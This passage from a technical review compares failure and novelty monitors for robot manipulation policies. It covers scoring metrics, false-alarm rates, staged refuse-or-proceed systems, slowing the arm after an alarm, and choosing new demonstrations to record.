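One of the two measures favours monitors that raise many alarms. Xu and colleagues' "weighted accuracy" is the catch rate times the policy's success rate, plus the true negative rate times its failure rate. In the can task, the policy succeeded 98% of the time in familiar conditions, so false alarms counted for 2% of the score. A monitor that raised an alarm in every run would have scored 98%. Xu and colleagues report that logpZO did particularly well on this measure. Random network distillation, which in their version also received the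 planned actions, was better at balancing missed failures and false alarms.

An obvious explanation for the change of view is that the 2025 policies were narrow. Each had learned one task from its own demonstrations, and the changes did hurt them:

| Task | Success in familiar conditions | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Can | 98% | 84% |
| Hammer transfer | 85% | 63% |
| Frame assembly | 77% | 53% |
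| Towel folding | 96% | 58% |
| Spill, one of two policies | 82% | 52% |

Even so, the policies succeeded in more than half of their runs after every change in the table. A detector that responded only to the change would have flagged all of those successes. Xu and colleagues scored familiar and changed conditions separately, so its balanced accuracy would have been 50%. To do better, logpZO had to respond to something that happened during the run. In their examples, its score jumped when the nut slipped out of the gripper and when both arms lost the hammer.

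Narrow training alone does not make novelty a good failure signal either. The Push-T policy of Römer and colleagues was also trained from scratch on one task, with 50 demonstrations, and the novelty detectors missed most of its failures. This is probably because a T-shaped block in the wrong place looks like the start of a successful demonstration, while a dropped hammer looks unlike any part of one.

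The studies also differ in how they tested false alarms. For one of their two types of policy, Xu and colleagues calibrated each simulated task on between 747 and 989 successful runs, while Römer and colleagues used 20. Thresholds from familiar scenes failed on the physical robot, so Xu and colleagues recalibrated with successful runs from the changed scene. The same problem later led other groups to reject novelty alarms in 2026.

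### How much is an early alarm worth?

Novelty detectors missed almost no failures in the LIBERO-Plus tests, and they raised alarms early. In the longest tasks, logpZO raised its first alarm about 100 actions before velocity-field disagreement (VFD) did, which could be enough time to stop the arm before it knocks something over.

But speed has to be weighed against false alarms, which Römer and colleagues do with a metric called timestep-wise accuracy. Each caught failure scores one minus its detection time, and each missed failure scores zero. The metric is the average of two numbers, the mean score over all failures and the true negative rate. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would get 0.50.

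| Scenes | logpZO | VFD |
|---|---|---|
| New lighting | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Moved camera | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| All six kinds of change | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Under new lighting, logpZO was therefore only slightly better than an alarm that never switches off. Its advantage was small when the camera moved and larger on the physical robot with new objects in the background. Early warning has a real advantage in some conditions, but not under new lighting.

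Seligmann and colleagues found a similar split between policies. They rated each method with one number that combines detection delay and the share of alarms that are correct. Lower is better, and a missed failure counts as detected only at the time limit. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, their novelty score got 0.20, their action score got 0.27, and the two combined got 0.18, the best result of any method tested. With π0.5, which failed less often, the novelty score did worse than the action score, at 0.52 against 0.46, and the combination got 0.47. This fits the idea that novelty becomes less useful as policies improve, though two policies are too few to establish it.

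### Uneven robustness

Policies cope much better with new lighting than with moved cameras, so a camera alarm seems to be a stronger sign of likely failure. In the best LIBERO-Plus results, E0.5 failed in 1.5% of the lighting variants and 15.6% of the camera variants. With the illustrative values used earlier, a request for help is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 10%, so these rates would justify one for a moved camera but not for new lighting.

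The kind of change is the useful information here, and an ordinary novelty score does not indicate it. In the first table of this section, the failure rate was about eight points higher when logpZO raised an alarm, for both camera and lighting changes. The difference between the 66% and 40% failure rates was already present before any alarm.

A separate classifier can supply the missing label. Zhu and colleagues trained one on seven kinds of change, and it correctly labelled 97% of the moved cameras and 83.5% of the lighting changes. They then tested how well different inputs predict failure after 60 actions. The AUROC was 0.67 for the label alone, 0.78 for measurements of the robot's actions, and 0.79 for both together.

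The label therefore adds little once the robot has been moving for a while. It is more useful before the robot moves, when there are no actions to measure. For moved cameras, checking the camera's position against a fixed marker on the table is simpler.

### Confident mistakes

Monitors that check whether a policy's planned motions agree with one another will miss a policy that is consistently wrong. Zhu and colleagues describe OpenVLA commanding the robot to lift and carry an object it had failed to grasp. In one run with a changed background, they saw nothing unusual in the robot's movements at action 60, and their predictor estimated a 42% risk of failure, below its alarm threshold. The robot barely moved between about actions 68 and 180 and ran out of time.

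A novelty score can catch some failures of this kind because it does not depend on the motion. The best argument for keeping one is the physical drawer task of Römer and colleagues, where the novelty score logpZO caught 72% of failures and VFD, a good action-based monitor, caught only 30%.

An image-based novelty alarm can catch a confident mistake only if the scene looks unfamiliar. If only the instruction changes, the camera images stay the same. The first-stage detector of Zhu and colleagues flagged 18 of 200 scenes with reworded instructions when given only the image, and 170 when also given the text. Even the combined monitor of Seligmann and colleagues can miss a robot that ignores its instruction.

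Checking progress towards the goal is a more direct remedy. *OLED* (2026) describes Sentinel, the full monitor by Agia and colleagues, which pairs STAC with a vision-language model that checks progress when the actions are consistent but do not solve the task. Such a check could detect an empty gripper whether or not the scene is familiar, but it may do so late because a lack of progress takes time to show.

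### Hands and fragile objects

A person's hand beside the bowl may not affect whether the robot succeeds, but most people would want the arm to slow down. When researchers label runs by task outcome alone, an alarm about the hand counts as false if the bowl reaches the plate.

This is a good objection to judging monitors by task success alone, but it only weakly supports novelty detectors. A hand at the edge of the image changes fewer image patches than a new lamp, so it may produce a lower novelty score. If people appeared in the demonstrations, as they did for the robot that Song and colleagues trained to work alongside a person, a hand is familiar and may not raise the score at all. A detector trained to find people, or a limit on the arm's force, addresses the danger directly.

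The case for novelty alarms is stronger for objects that nobody thought to list. An operator can program a robot to be careful around hands and wine glasses, but not around every fragile thing someone might put on the table. A vision-language model could examine whatever triggered the alarm, if it is asked about harm as well as the task. The filter in FIDeL treats a person walking in the background as benign. That is reasonable for soldering but could be dangerous if the person reached towards the arm. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on their monitor alone for safety around people, because it offers no formal guarantee.

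### Using the score without stopping the robot

Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, tested a staged response. Before the robot moves, their system computes a Mahalanobis distance from an embedding of the first camera images and the instruction. A small neural network, trained on successful and failed runs, then chooses one of three responses:

- The robot starts the task.
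- A vision-language model describes the scene and the steps required, and the system adds this text to the instruction and computes the score again. The robot starts only if the new score looks familiar.
- The robot refuses the task.

The tests covered 1,440 simulated episodes with SmolVLA and π0, including episodes with different objects, positions, wording, tasks and environments. The system refused 682 episodes, 641 of which would have failed. Without the system, the two policies succeeded in 637 episodes, so it unnecessarily refused at most 41 of these, or 6%. Of the 758 episodes that went ahead, 708 succeeded.

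Part of this result was easy to achieve. When objects had moved or the task had changed, the policies alone succeeded in only 14 of 480 episodes, so refusing every episode would nearly always have been right. The changed environments, where the policies alone succeeded in 74 of 240 episodes, are a fairer test of visual change. The system refused 128 of these episodes, 122 of which would have failed, so it prevented 73% of the failures and refused at most 8% of the runs that would have succeeded.

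These rates are much better than those of plain novelty detectors in altered scenes, probably mainly because training on outcomes let the network learn how much novelty each policy could handle. On the episodes with moved objects or changed tasks, it rejected 236 of 240 for SmolVLA but only 195 for π0, which succeeded slightly more often. However, unlike logpZO, the system needs failed runs for training.

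The results on a physical robot were less clear. With unfamiliar objects added to the table, SmolVLA alone succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts. With the staged system, the robot went ahead 15 times and succeeded every time. But four of the 15 refusals were unnecessary, a large number compared with SmolVLA's 11 successes alone. Izzo and colleagues also have the system decide only once, before the first action, so it cannot respond if a bowl slips later.

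#### The danger of a gate

A staged system can also fail silently if further checking depends on novelty. In VLA-Scope, the first stage kept 45 runs that later failed from reaching the failure predictor. These were about 21% of the altered runs it held back, which is far too many to leave unchecked.

The gate brought almost no benefit in return. After 60 actions, the failure predictor's AUROC was 0.853 on the runs that passed the gate and 0.850 on all runs. Updating the risk estimate takes less than a millisecond once the system has recorded the policy's internal state, so skipping it saves little computation. The two parts of the first stage could also give contradictory results. The classifier correctly labelled all 200 reworded instructions, but the gate held back 30 of them as familiar.

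A better design would run the failure predictor every time and include the novelty score among its inputs. The predictor's training data would have to include familiar scenes, which Zhu and colleagues left out. Using the novelty score as a gate makes more sense when the next check takes a lot of compute, such as a query to a large vision-language model, but an action-based monitor should also be able to trigger that check.

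#### Slowing down

Slowing the arm is a milder response than stopping it. At half speed, a moving arm has a quarter of the kinetic energy, and a person has twice as long to react. Slowing the arm also takes no staff time if nobody has to attend.

Slowing the robot after an alarm makes runs take longer. In the earlier example of a policy that succeeds 98.5% of the time under new lighting, logpZO raised an alarm in 734 of 1,000 runs. If all runs normally take the same time and the robot works at half speed after an alarm, those 1,000 runs could take up to 73% longer in total. Almost all the added time would go to runs that would have succeeded anyway. Slowing down is easier to justify when a separate sensor shows that a person is within the robot's reach. The policy also learned from demonstrations at normal speed, so its success rate at half speed would need testing.

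#### Choosing what to record next

Novelty might also help an operator decide which new demonstrations to collect. Römer and colleagues tested a close relative of this idea. One method chose starting scenes that looked as different as possible from each other. Another favoured tasks and scenes on which copies of the policy disagreed about what to do, as measured by VFD. The table gives average success over the last three rounds of training:

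| Policy | Random choice | Visually diverse scenes | Disagreement between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T policy | 46.3% | 51.2% | 59.3% |
| SmolVLA | 52.6% | 53.1% | 66.1% |
| X-VLA | 45.1% | 49.0% | 52.9% |
| FastWAM | 64.8% | 63.9% | 74.8% |

A scene can look new without containing anything the policy still has to learn. For SmolVLA and FastWAM, choosing by visual diversity was no better than choosing at random. On a physical robot, choosing by disagreement led to 47% success after 150 demonstrations, compared with 39% for random choice and less for visual diversity.

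The policies in these experiments were learning new tasks, so the results don't show how best to make a policy robust to a new lamp. Recordings under the lamp are useful for that if the policy fails there, but largely redundant if it already succeeds.

Successful runs in unfamiliar scenes still help a failure predictor learn which changes are harmless. An operator could let low-risk runs continue after a novelty alarm, record how they end, and add them to the predictor's training data.
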